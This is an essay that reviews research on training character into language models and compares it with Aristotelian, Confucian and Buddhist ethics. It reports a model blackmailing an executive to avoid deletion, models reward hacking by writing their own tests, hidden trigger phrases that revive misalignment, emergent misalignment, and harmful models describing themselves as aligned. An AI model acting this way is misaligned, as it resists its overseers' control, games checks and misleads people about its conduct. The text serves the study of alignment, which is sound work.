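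The virtue-trained models sometimes acted in ways that were clearly not virtuous. In one trial, the virtue-trained Qwen model threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its deletion. Its instructions for that trial put practical results above ethics, but the virtue constitution forbids exploiting anyone's vulnerability. In another scenario, the same model authorised shipping a drug in 48.3% of trials, despite a warning that about 3% of patients might have a serious reaction. Training on a few hundred refusals explained in the language of virtue evidently does not produce the practical wisdom that Aristotle thought virtue required.

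*Does Anthropic's Constitution Really Capture Virtue Ethics?* offers a reason to expect this. It argues that training from a constitution starts from principles and judgments of single acts, whereas virtue ethics starts from character. The objection applies well to these experiments, in which a critic checked one answer at a time. It is weaker against habituation in general, since Aristotle's learners also begin with single acts.

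A further difficulty is that a virtue is supposed to be hard to change, so if the developers made a mistake about what virtue is, it would be harder to correct. *Aligning to Virtues* counts this stability as an advantage, because an AI that starts out virtuous should more easily keep its values when later training pushes against them.

### Roles as an alternative

A Confucian ideal, which neither study tested, might avoid some of the conflict between independence and obedience. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes a Confucian ethics built around five relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, friend and friend, and ruler and subject. A good subject serves the ruler but does not do whatever the ruler wants. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises a disciple to oppose his ruler openly rather than deceive him (14.22), and says elsewhere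 that a great minister who can no longer serve by the Way should stop serving.

For an AI, such a role could combine accepting supervision, objecting openly, and refusing to take part in wrongdoing. The virtue and obedience constitutions both mention the assistant's role, but the virtue constitution leaves the role's limits to the assistant's own reason, while the obedience constitution treats the user as the proper source of judgment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related proposal, without relying on Confucius, that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than one person's preferences or the whole of human morality.

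If role training works, a model should rarely approve the harmful action and rarely obstruct a decision about itself. The existing test could not confirm this, because it counts both blackmail and a polite request to reconsider as acting against the decision. An honest minister who asked for a decision to be reconsidered would therefore score badly. Researchers would have to report open objections separately from threats, evasion and refusal to comply.

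A Confucian might also doubt that the idea transfers to AI, because people first learn these roles in a family, which a model doesn't have. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* suggests that a Confucian might advise caution about entering relationships with AI.

### Learning from one's own answers

In the main Mistral-7B experiments, another model wrote the safety answers, while Qwen and Mistral Large wrote and revised their own. The contrast between virtue and obedience appeared in both cases. If Aristotle is right about learning by doing, one might expect a model to gain more from its own answers than from another model's.

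A small experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety offers preliminary evidence on this, and on whether good conduct spreads from one subject to another. The experimenters had GPT-4o write about 6,000 questions on bioethics and answer them using four standard principles of medical ethics. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on the answers and tested it on environmental policy. Its average score for good conduct rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, and its score for coherence rose from 81.8 to 84.9. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed.

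GPT-4o wrote the training answers and the test questions and scored the results, so the gain may partly reflect its own style. The one pair of answers that the experimenters compared in detail also suggests this. When asked whether fishing quotas should apply even if communities lose their livelihood, the original model listed points for and against, with one point appearing on both sides. The trained model gave an opinion, which is a better answer but not clearly a more ethical one.

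The experimenters then took 6,000 requests from a general training set covering a wide range of ordinary uses, without selecting for good or bad conduct. They trained one copy of the small model on answers by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another on the small model's own answers to the same requests. Training on its own answers improved both the conduct and coherence scores. Training on the larger models' answers left the conduct score about the same but made the model less coherent. When asked about the symptoms of diabetes, that copy began its answer with "Oxymoron alert!" When the experimenters mixed the two sets of answers, both scores rose steadily with the share of the model's own answers, but coherence passed its original level only when that share was above half.

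The toy model of training shows why a model's own answers do little damage. Suppose it gives the wanted answer 27% of the time and trains on its own answers without any scoring. The wanted answer turns up in 27% of the examples, with a gradient of −0.73 for its score, and the other answer turns up in 73%, with a gradient of +0.27. The average is

$$0.27 \times (-0.73) + 0.73 \times 0.27 = 0$$

so the first step changes nothing on average. In practice the small model went over the same answers eight times, which probably strengthened tendencies it already had. That may help a model whose answers are mostly good, but it would equally strengthen bad ones.

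Training on another model's answers can also work well. GPT-4o wrote the bioethics answers, and training on them made the same small model more coherent. The ordinary answers from another model may have done harm because they were too varied or too difficult for a model of that size to imitate, rather than because another model wrote them. The Harvard results fit the earlier evidence that training a model on its own outputs helps to preserve what it can already do. To improve by training on those outputs, the model still needs someone to select or correct them, as Aristotle's lyre-player needs a teacher.

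## How widely and how long trained character holds

Developers often train a model under one system prompt, and customers then use it under many others. A law firm may end up using a model trained as a cheerful tutor. The role can change even when the questions stay the same, so separate experiments are needed to test whether a tendency carries over from one role to another.

### Behaviour learned in a role

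*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every chat model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when nobody gives it another role, and that this persona influences its answers in all other roles. If so, training in a role close to the default also changes the default, and the trained behaviour spreads to other roles, while training in a distant role changes little outside that role.

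In a small experiment, fine-tuning the model Qwen3-4B without a system prompt raised its acceptance of harmful requests from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%, although the original model accepted none under that prompt. A prompt telling the original model to accept everything raised its rate only to 76.1%. So an instruction can weaken a default tendency without fully replacing it.

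To measure how far a behaviour spreads, Zhao and colleagues calculate its narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Narrowness is how often a model shows a behaviour in the role it was trained in, minus how often it does so in other roles, leaving out prompts that ask for the behaviour. In an invented example, a model trained in the role of a merchant cheats on 70% of tasks as a merchant and on 10% in other roles, so its narrowness is 60 points. A value near zero means that the behaviour has spread fully to other roles, provided the model learned it at all.

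The main experiment covered four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, confirming whatever answer the user proposes, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The goblin behaviour comes from a real case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors in a "nerdy" persona, and its chatbot began to mention goblins where they did not belong. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant" and personas such as a merchant, an amnesiac and a homunculus.

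Before this training, the researchers recorded each model's activations on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and used the averages to measure how far each role was from the default. Behaviour learned in more distant roles stayed more confined to those roles. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for a Llama model.

They then tested whether changing the distance would change narrowness. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts in a role as it would with no role, then trained reward hacking in that same role. Narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5 for a playful mentor and 2.0 instead of 34.6 for a competitor, meaning the model cheated about as often in other roles as in the one it had trained in. Training the mentor to respond like an angel, an amnesiac or the competitor reduced narrowness less, to between 7.4 and 11.6 points.

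Earlier training had a similar effect. Models trained to mention goblins in three particular roles did so in only 0.4% of answers in other roles. But in a model that had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate in other roles from 46.4% to 68.0%.

Similarity between characters could explain some of this. The default assistant is bland and probably has something in common with most other characters, while a homunculus has little in common with a merchant. Behaviour learned by the most typical character would then spread furthest even if no persona underlies the others. Researchers could test whether a role's average distance from the test roles is a better predictor of how narrowly its learned behaviour spreads than its distance from the default assistant.

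Some evidence supports a shared component. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that open the assistant's answer, which are the same in every role. Narrower behaviours depended more on the system prompt, and broader ones more on the shared tokens.

The theory also suggested preventing the spread by penalising, during training, any change in the model's answers under the default prompt. With ordinary training as a helpful assistant, Qwen cheated on 69.0% of coding tasks in that role and 69.5% in others. With the penalty, it cheated on 74.2% in the helpful assistant role and 10.7% in others.

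In reinforcement learning, the penalty nearly eliminated cheating. The model could earn full marks by writing its own test function, and after ordinary training it did so in 42–55% of answers, even under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the bad answers, so the penalty can only limit where they appear. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the trick before it can be rewarded for it, and a model held close to its default probably seldom tries it.

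### Why character training can still be narrow

Anthropic trains Claude's character mainly into the default assistant, so it should spread widely if the persona hierarchy model is right. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions unwanted conduct by Claude and other AIs, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

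Incidents like these show that the training failed in some situations, but not whether the tendency it produced was narrow or weak everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior is clearer evidence of narrowness, because its good conduct in the blackmail dilemmas did not carry over well to unfamiliar situations.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of context. Zhao and colleagues changed one or two sentences at the start of a conversation and kept the tasks the same. Claude's contexts also differ in task, software tools and length of work. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to contexts that build up over many turns or come from a document. A tendency can therefore hold in every role a tester assigns but fail when the model starts a different kind of work.

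Doris would call both patterns local traits, one tied to a role and the other to a task. If we again treat a role as a kind of life, the Yoga account fits the first pattern better, because a tendency learned in one role would lie dormant in the others. But it doesn't explain why tendencies learned in the default role should carry over to all the others.

### How much training it takes

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, measured how a trait grows with the amount of training. They wanted models to be averse to risking money and other resources, so that an AI with bad aims might accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on seizing much more.

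The target was a definite degree of caution, given by the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

where $x$ is a gain in dollars. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average utility is −(0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1), or −0.684, which equals the utility of a certain $38. An agent indifferent to risk would value the flip at $50. The cautious agent is not timid, however. It values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so it turns down a certain $5 to take that chance.

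Dhoot and colleagues described this character in twelve constitutions of first-person statements. For each constitution, they gave the text to a frozen copy of a model and trained a second copy, which did not have the text, to match the first copy's probabilities. The second copy wrote its own answers to 960 open-ended situations, such as how to divide a research budget. None of these situations used the main test's format, a menu of options with numerical odds.

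Two models from Google's Gemma family hardly changed over about the first two million tokens, then became much more cautious. Two Qwen models started out more cautious and improved early, but levelled off below the Gemma models.

A sudden rise in behaviour does not require a sudden change in learning. In the toy model described earlier, suppose that the wanted answer starts 8 points behind the other answer instead of 1, with the same learning rate:

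| Repetitions | Probability of wanted answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |

The gap between the scores shrinks by almost a full point at each of the first few repetitions, but a tester would notice little change until the fifth or sixth. This also fits the earlier improvement of the Qwen models, which had a smaller gap to close, though it doesn't explain why they levelled off. Śrīdhara's account of repetition agrees with the toy arithmetic here, so the threshold is not evidence for one over the other.

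More training on the main test did not always produce a broader disposition. Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the decisions, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or by making the model act through a software tool. The best Qwen models trained on a constitution chose correctly in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46–57% for Qwen models trained directly on questions from the main test. Among Gemma models, the directly trained ones did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favors the constitutions because it uses the best of twelve.

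Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples of good and bad gambles usually didn't help, and on Gemma it often reduced the effect. Aristotle thought learners pick up a way of valuing things from particular cases, so he would have expected the examples to help more. But these examples were part of a description, and the model did not practise on them.

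The only consistent side effect of the training was a stronger preference for short-term rewards, which appeared in all four models. Power-seeking changed only modestly. Caution about risk does not imply impatience, since a cautious person may save for decades. A simple explanation is that the models learned to settle for a smaller, surer sum, which also made a smaller, earlier sum more attractive. If so, the similarity baseline predicts the side effect without any theory of character. The persona selection model could also explain it if people who write about wanting modest, reliable pay tend to want it soon, but that would have to be checked in the pretraining text.

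### Undoing the training

A settled state should be hard to reverse as well as slow to form. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI took a copy of GPT-4o that had developed emergent misalignment through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers was 0%. Betley and colleagues had used 6,000 insecure examples to produce the effect. OpenAI reports that a small amount of good data on unrelated subjects can also reverse the misalignment.

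Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found a less complete recovery. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then on the right answers to the same questions. At each stage they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, asked what they would prefer to do in various situations, and asked them to describe themselves, for example as good or evil. The scores below are averages over the three models and run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

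| Measure | Original models | After wrong answers | After right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-description | Near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The largest model recovered best, with its harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller ones remained much more harmful than at the start. With insecure code followed by secure code, the average fell from 0.39 to 0.24, and the smallest model did not improve at all.

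Vaugrante and colleagues' result differs from OpenAI's partly because of how they tested. They drew ten replies to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one, so a model that behaves well nine times out of ten can still get a bad score. This makes their method a poor measure of how a model usually behaves, but a better measure of whether the harmful tendency is gone.

Either result makes it hard to call the misalignment a hexis, which should give way only to long practice of the opposite. The good character from the original training is not a hexis either. A defender of Aristotle could say that it is, and that the quick recovery shows how firm it was, because the misalignment was only a passing condition, like a chill in a healthy body. But training on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions was enough to bring the largest model's harmfulness to 0.80, and a hexis does not give way so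 easily, even if it comes back easily. Xunzi's comparison of character to bent wood has the same difficulty, since a short course of training could change the model's behavior in either direction.

Mencius, who would expect some recovery even without new lessons in goodness, has more support. Retraining on secure code does not test his view, because secure code is itself such a lesson. The model that OpenAI trained on documents about badly behaved AIs is a better test. The documents worsened its conduct in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training, which contained no safety lessons. The support is limited, because reasoning training may wear away the effects of any documents the model was recently trained on, good or bad.

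The toy model does not explain why recovery can be so quick. In it, cancelling four repetitions takes four opposite ones, whereas OpenAI's 120 good examples undid the broad effect of far more bad ones. Something in the model must have made good conduct easier to restore than to disrupt, possibly the much larger amount of earlier training in good conduct, most of which the insecure code had left in place. The repaired model is a concern for the same reason, since the 120 examples may have left most of the bad training in place.

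### How to tell whether a tendency is gone

A score of 0% does not show whether a tendency is burnt, in Vyāsa's sense, or only dormant.

Tests can miss rare failures. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 1,000 trials, but it would give about 3,000 in a million conversations.

A test may also miss misalignment because it lacks the cue that triggers it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on risky financial advice, always with the line "The session number is 849172." in the system prompt. After ordinary training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 57.1% of the time with this line and 48.8% without it. When they added the penalty for changing the default persona, the rates were 68.8% with the line and 3.3% without it. A tester who did not know the number would think the second model much safer, although it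 was more misaligned when the number appeared. Inoculated models likewise seemed safe until a phrase resembling the training prompt brought the misalignment back.

Asking a model how it behaves can't replace finding the cue. Across the models that Vaugrante and colleagues tested, self-descriptions correlated with conduct at 0.79. After realignment, however, stated intentions had returned about 90% of the way to their original level, while the harmfulness of replies had returned only 44% of the way. Vaugrante and colleagues also accept that a model may learn to describe itself as harmful or harmless as it learns any other answer, without examining itself. A tester who relied on these self-descriptions could overlook latent tendencies, as the monk Māluṅkyaputta did.

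A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals more. When OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the model occasionally wrote that it had a "bad boy persona". But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so this evidence may become scarcer. Researchers can look at a model's activations instead. OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters and becomes more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models.

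Even so, finding this feature in a repaired model would not show that the bad tendency remains, because any model that can follow a novel has to represent its villains. Nadaf tried and failed to edit misalignment out of the weights, and had the same difficulty separating the tendency to behave badly from the ability to represent bad behavior.

The retraining test that the Yoga account suggests can get around this difficulty. Researchers would compare a model that became misaligned through insecure code and recovered through secure code with one trained only on the secure code. Both would be equally able to represent villains. Researchers would train both models on small, equal doses of bad medical advice, then ask them unrelated questions. If the first model became misaligned after fewer examples, some of its old tendency had survived. The test uses medical advice because more insecure code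 might only revive the first model's memory of how to write it.

If the two models relapsed at the same rate, the tendency would be gone in the sense that its history no longer made a difference. It still would not be burnt in Vyāsa's sense, because developers can train any tendency back into a model as long as they can change its weights.

The same experiment could compare correcting a mistaken view, the Buddhist remedy, with practising the opposite conduct. One group of models would be retrained to write secure code, and another to write the same code with an explanation of who would be hurt by a hidden flaw. Training would continue until both groups gave no misaligned answers in a large test. The Buddhist account predicts that the second group would then relapse only after more training on bad medical advice than the first. Vyāsa might expect the first group to be just as resistant if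 it had practised the opposite conduct for long enough.

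## Performing a character and having one

A language model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes around the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether the model also treats this statement as true internally. If it doesn't, a model could likewise perform a good character in conversation without having one.

### Reading what a model treats as true

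They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, they gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its activations at the last token of each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training sets the weights so that the sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. They then rescaled the sums:

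$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum for this statement} - \text{average for false statements}}{\text{average for true statements} - \text{average for false statements}}$$

A typical false statement therefore scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. For example, if false statements averaged −3 and true ones averaged 2, a statement with a sum of −2.75 would score 0.05.

The characters were ten historical people, including Charles Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each character, another model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. On the same topics, it also wrote 120 false statements that the character would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what the model treats as true, the scores of the false statements Darwin would have believed should rise more than the scores of those he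 would have rejected.

The researchers added two tests of behaviour. In the first, they made the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, told it that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

A truth probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning on those characters, but they had scored nearly as high before it. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than its level.

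### Training a character to describe itself

Sturgeon and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, on 300 in-character answers for each character, with a more thorough method that Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had published in *Open Character Training*. It has three stages:

1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten first-person statements describing the character, for example that it likes to tease people gently.
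2. **Distillation.** A teacher model reads the constitution and answers prompts in character. The student model answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the teacher's answers more likely relative to the student's own.
3. **Introspection.** The student writes 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and trains on all of them.

The third stage adds details that the constitution lacks. For example, a Llama model being trained to be nonchalant wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

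Maiya and colleagues gave three small models eleven characters, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and used a classifier to predict the character from the answers. Characters that came only from a system prompt often disappeared, while trained characters mostly remained.

In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama after distillation alone and 0.95 after distillation and introspection. For a Qwen model, the scores were 0.66 and 0.86.

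If thinking is a form of practice, as in the Buddhist accounts, introspection should help. But the third stage also adds 12,000 training examples, which might have helped regardless of their topic. A fair control would use the same number of in-character conversations in which the model never discusses itself.

The training also changed traits that the constitutions did not mention. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly gave each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model then judged which trait it had chosen. Training towards a desired trait made the models avoid its opposites. The three models' rankings of the traits correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

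### Three depths of change

The table gives Sturgeon and colleagues' results for the large Llama model. The last row is for a model they made emergently misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice.

| Training | Change in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
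| Harmful fine-tuning | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to perform the character fluently. It stayed in character in 98% of its answers to questions about its name, birthplace and work, but when challenged it gave up most of the character's false beliefs, often while still speaking as the character. It stood by 65% of the true claims the character would have accepted, so pressure alone doesn't explain why it gave up the false ones.

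After Open Character Training, the model defended the character's errors about as firmly as the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the truth-score figure of 0.12 once as a rise in the score and once as the gap between the character's errors and the matched falsehoods, so it may not be strictly comparable with the other two.

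The misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, yet its truth scores changed the most. The change was greatest for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, and close to zero for statements about neutral subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while harmful fine-tuning partly reshapes the model's view of the world. Harmful fine-tuning still had the larger effect when they trained characters on the same number of examples.

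The comparison is imperfect, however, because praise for a dictator involves a value judgment as well as a factual claim, while the existence of the aether is purely a question of fact. The ranking also depends on the measure. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations, and training can change that direction. The new direction's similarity to the old one, where 1 means no change, was 0.58 after harmful fine-tuning and 0.40 after Open Character Training, so the character training changed the model more by this measure.

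Aristotle says in Book VII of the *Ethics* that people who have just begun to learn a subject can string its phrases together but don't yet know it, because it has to become part of them, and that takes time. He says that people giving in to temptation speak fine words the way actors speak their lines. This comparison describes the ordinary fine-tuned model well.

The model also has something in common with the continent person, who does right against a contrary desire. It makes claims that conflict with what it treats as true, and it abandons them under mild pressure. The probe's truth scores correlate weakly (0.21) with whether the fine-tuned models defend a claim. The models defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below. A belief about the aether is not a desire, but Aristotle used pleasure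 and pain as signs of a person's inner state, and a measurement of activations could serve as a similar sign for a model.

Open Character Training comes closer to producing a firm state, since the character persists despite a direct instruction to drop it. Neither study tested whether the character also persists after retraining, which has quickly undone other trained tendencies.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as good

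In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that whether a model describes itself as malicious after harmful training depends on the training data. Such a self-description would be expected if the training had given the model a malicious character. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on six harmful datasets, showed each resulting model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer.

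Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports tips or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials and gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

The same split appeared when Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

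The split may come from how the datasets were written rather than from their subjects, since the financial, sports and medical datasets all came from one earlier study and the other three came from elsewhere. Or the second group of models may have learned a deceitful character, since someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program would also claim to be trustworthy. Researchers could test this by applying a truth probe to the sentence "I am an aligned AI" in both groups. If a model is lying about itself, the probe should classify the sentence as false.

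Preliminary results from Weckauff and colleagues suggest a third explanation. The activation direction that tracks harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracks self-assessment, so training may change one without changing the other much.

The mismatched models describe themselves favorably, much as the village worthy thinks well of himself. Unlike him, though, they behave in ways that anyone could fault. A safety check that relied on self-description would pass both.

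Aristotle's distinction between vice and incontinence does not fit these models well either. He says that vice is unaware of itself while incontinence is not, and these models do seem unaware. But he also says that vicious people stand by what they choose, and the insecure-code model disowned its harmful answers when it saw them. The models trained on harmful financial, sports and medical advice stood by theirs, so they are more like Aristotle's vicious person in that respect, though they also describe themselves as bad.

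### Why philosophers deny that machines can be virtuous

However deeply training changes these models, many philosophers would say that none of them has a character in Aristotle's sense, though these philosophers disagree about what is missing.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that a machine would lack practical wisdom. They grant for the sake of argument that training could give it the morals of a nice teenager, because good habits are regular enough to learn from examples. But a wise adult also knows when to depart from the usual response, and they argue that no rule or generalization from cases can supply that knowledge. Suppose someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. A teenager might insist on keeping the promise, while an adult might judge that this one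 can be broken. A machine trained on examples of respect and on examples of fairness would need a third set of examples to decide between them, and perhaps a fourth to decide how to apply the third.

This regress arises only if each principle has its own training set. Anthropic's advice about the power grid weighed several considerations in a single answer, and a model can learn from whole judgments like that. Burnyeat's well-brought-up child learns in much the same way.

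Groff and Symons's deeper reply is that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise no regular pattern can describe, not even a probabilistic one. If so, experiments cannot settle whether a model has it, because no record of good decisions could show that it does. They also expect trained machines to be rigid and conformist when values conflict. This more concrete claim can be tested, and the results so far are mixed. The advice-trained Claude weighed the interests of everyone involved in the blackmail test, but the virtue-trained Qwen model authorised shipping a risky drug in nearly half of its test runs.

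In *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) distinguish being virtuous from behaving virtuously. They imagine a child in the path of a vehicle, whom a person, a robot or a rolling stone could push to safety. They accept that a robot that has learned to protect children acts more like the person than the stone. They also allow that machines may soon meet Aristotle's first two conditions, acting with knowledge and choosing an act for its own sake. But they deny that machines can have the right feelings, a firm character, the right reasons or practical wisdom.

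It is hard to see how a machine could choose an act for its own sake and still never act for the right reasons. Constantinescu and Crisp seem to mean that a virtuous person *experiences* a situation as calling for the act, so their objection depends mostly on feeling and consciousness. Their point about firmness does not depend on either, and it is supported by the fact that a little retraining easily changes a model.

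Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets consciousness aside and asks what a system would need in order to have a character of its own. Zare accepts that models have something that works like emotion. In one experiment that Zare cites, researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotion concepts, and its rates of blackmail and flattery changed. Character requires three further things:

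- **Bodily stakes.** Something must matter to the system's own continued operation. A model can ignore a sentence about a low battery, but a robot cannot ignore the battery. An enforced limit on computing time might also count.
- **Continuity over time.** What happens to the system must change how it later evaluates and acts. Looking up a record of past conversations is not enough.
- **An integrated self-model.** The system's history and values must belong to a lasting representation of itself, which a new prompt cannot simply replace.

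Zare admits that the case for these conditions is an argument, not a demonstration. The second condition is the most convincing. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so facing danger in use does not make it braver. The first is less clearly part of good character, and Zare warns that a machine with a stake in its own survival could be dangerous.

Zare also separates how an agent reads a situation from how it acts on that reading:

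$$a_t = \pi(x_t, \hat{c}_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $x_t$ the agent's internal state, $\hat{c}_t$ its estimate of what the situation involves, and $\pi$ its way of acting. On this view, practical wisdom includes getting $\hat{c}_t$ right. The hurried seminary students who failed to notice that a man needed help got $\hat{c}_t$ wrong, though their $\pi$ may have been good.

Zare proposes distinguishing a disposition from mere compliance by disturbing a model's internal state for some time, then stopping and checking whether the model returns to appropriate behaviour without the original prompt. The test needs a second model that behaves the same way beforehand but acquired that behaviour differently, for example through a prompt. If both recover equally well, the test has not distinguished them. Recovery would not show that the disposition is good, because a vice can be just as stable.

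Noller (2026), in *Artificial Moral Characters*, argues that the regular conduct of a model trained on a constitution is not virtue, because virtue requires a body, feelings and practical judgment. Noller treats "artificial moral character" as a useful name for the way people build their own moral commitments into technical systems, and concludes that ethical attention should go to the whole arrangement of developers, rules, models and users. This is a good account of who is responsible for a model's conduct, but a less good explanation of the conduct itself. Anyone can download the models that Maiya and colleagues trained, and the weights carry the trained tendencies without any further involvement from the developers.

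### Prediction without virtue

Even if all these objections are right, a theory of character could still predict what models do. According to Aristotle's theory, certain kinds of practice lead to certain patterns of conduct. Researchers can check whether a model's practice leads to the predicted conduct without deciding whether the model deserves praise.

Ohlhorst (2025), in *Virtues for AI*, distinguishes two ways that philosophers define a virtue. Some define it by its good motive, and others by its reliable results, just as skill in archery is the ability to hit the target. Ohlhorst suggests that machines could have virtues of the second kind without being agents. Aristotle's virtues are of the first kind, so some of his predictions depend on motives that a model may lack.

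| Aristotle's expectation | If pleasure, choice and agency are removed |
|---|---|
| Practice in one kind of injustice encourages other kinds | Survives, since it requires only a way to classify acts |
| A settled tendency gives way only to long practice of the opposite | Survives |
| Explanations work better after practice than before | Survives |
| The same act done for different purposes leaves different tendencies | Survives only if a purpose stated in the text can replace a choice |
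| Self-control fails under strain sooner than virtue does | Needs another sign of inner conflict, such as a truth probe |
| A person with one full virtue has them all | Lost, unless a model can have practical wisdom |

The remaining predictions lose part of their explanation. Aristotle thought that a just person keeps acting justly because she enjoys it and sees why it is right. Without this enjoyment and understanding, the claim that the tendency will last is only a generalization about training. It may still be true, but there is less reason to expect it in advance. The Confucian warning about village worthies is almost unaffected, because it concerns whose approval shapes conduct and doesn't depend on what the learner feels.

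### Whether the Buddhist account loses less

A Buddhist should be least troubled by Zare's second and third conditions, continuity and a self-model. *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* summarises the traditional view that what people call a self is a composite of form, feeling, perception, mental formations and consciousness, with no permanent core. Vasubandhu's dyed-flower explanation of karma does not require a series of mental states to have a lasting owner or to represent itself as one.

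The Yogācāra school distinguished the thought "this is I" from the storehouse consciousness, so its view also allows a model's self-description to differ from its behaviour, as it did in half of the models that Weckauff and colleagues trained. The view is consistent with this result but did not predict it, because no Yogācāra text specifies which training would produce such a mismatch.

The Buddhist account fits AI models less well on feeling and intention. It counts feeling and consciousness among the five components of a person, and latent tendencies usually need a feeling to trigger them. If a model has no conscious moments, it has no intentions in the Abhidhamma's sense and so no karma, and the theory does not apply to the lasting effects of its training. A Buddhist can avoid this by counting the intention stated in the training text instead, but Aristotle's defenders can likewise count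 the choice stated there.
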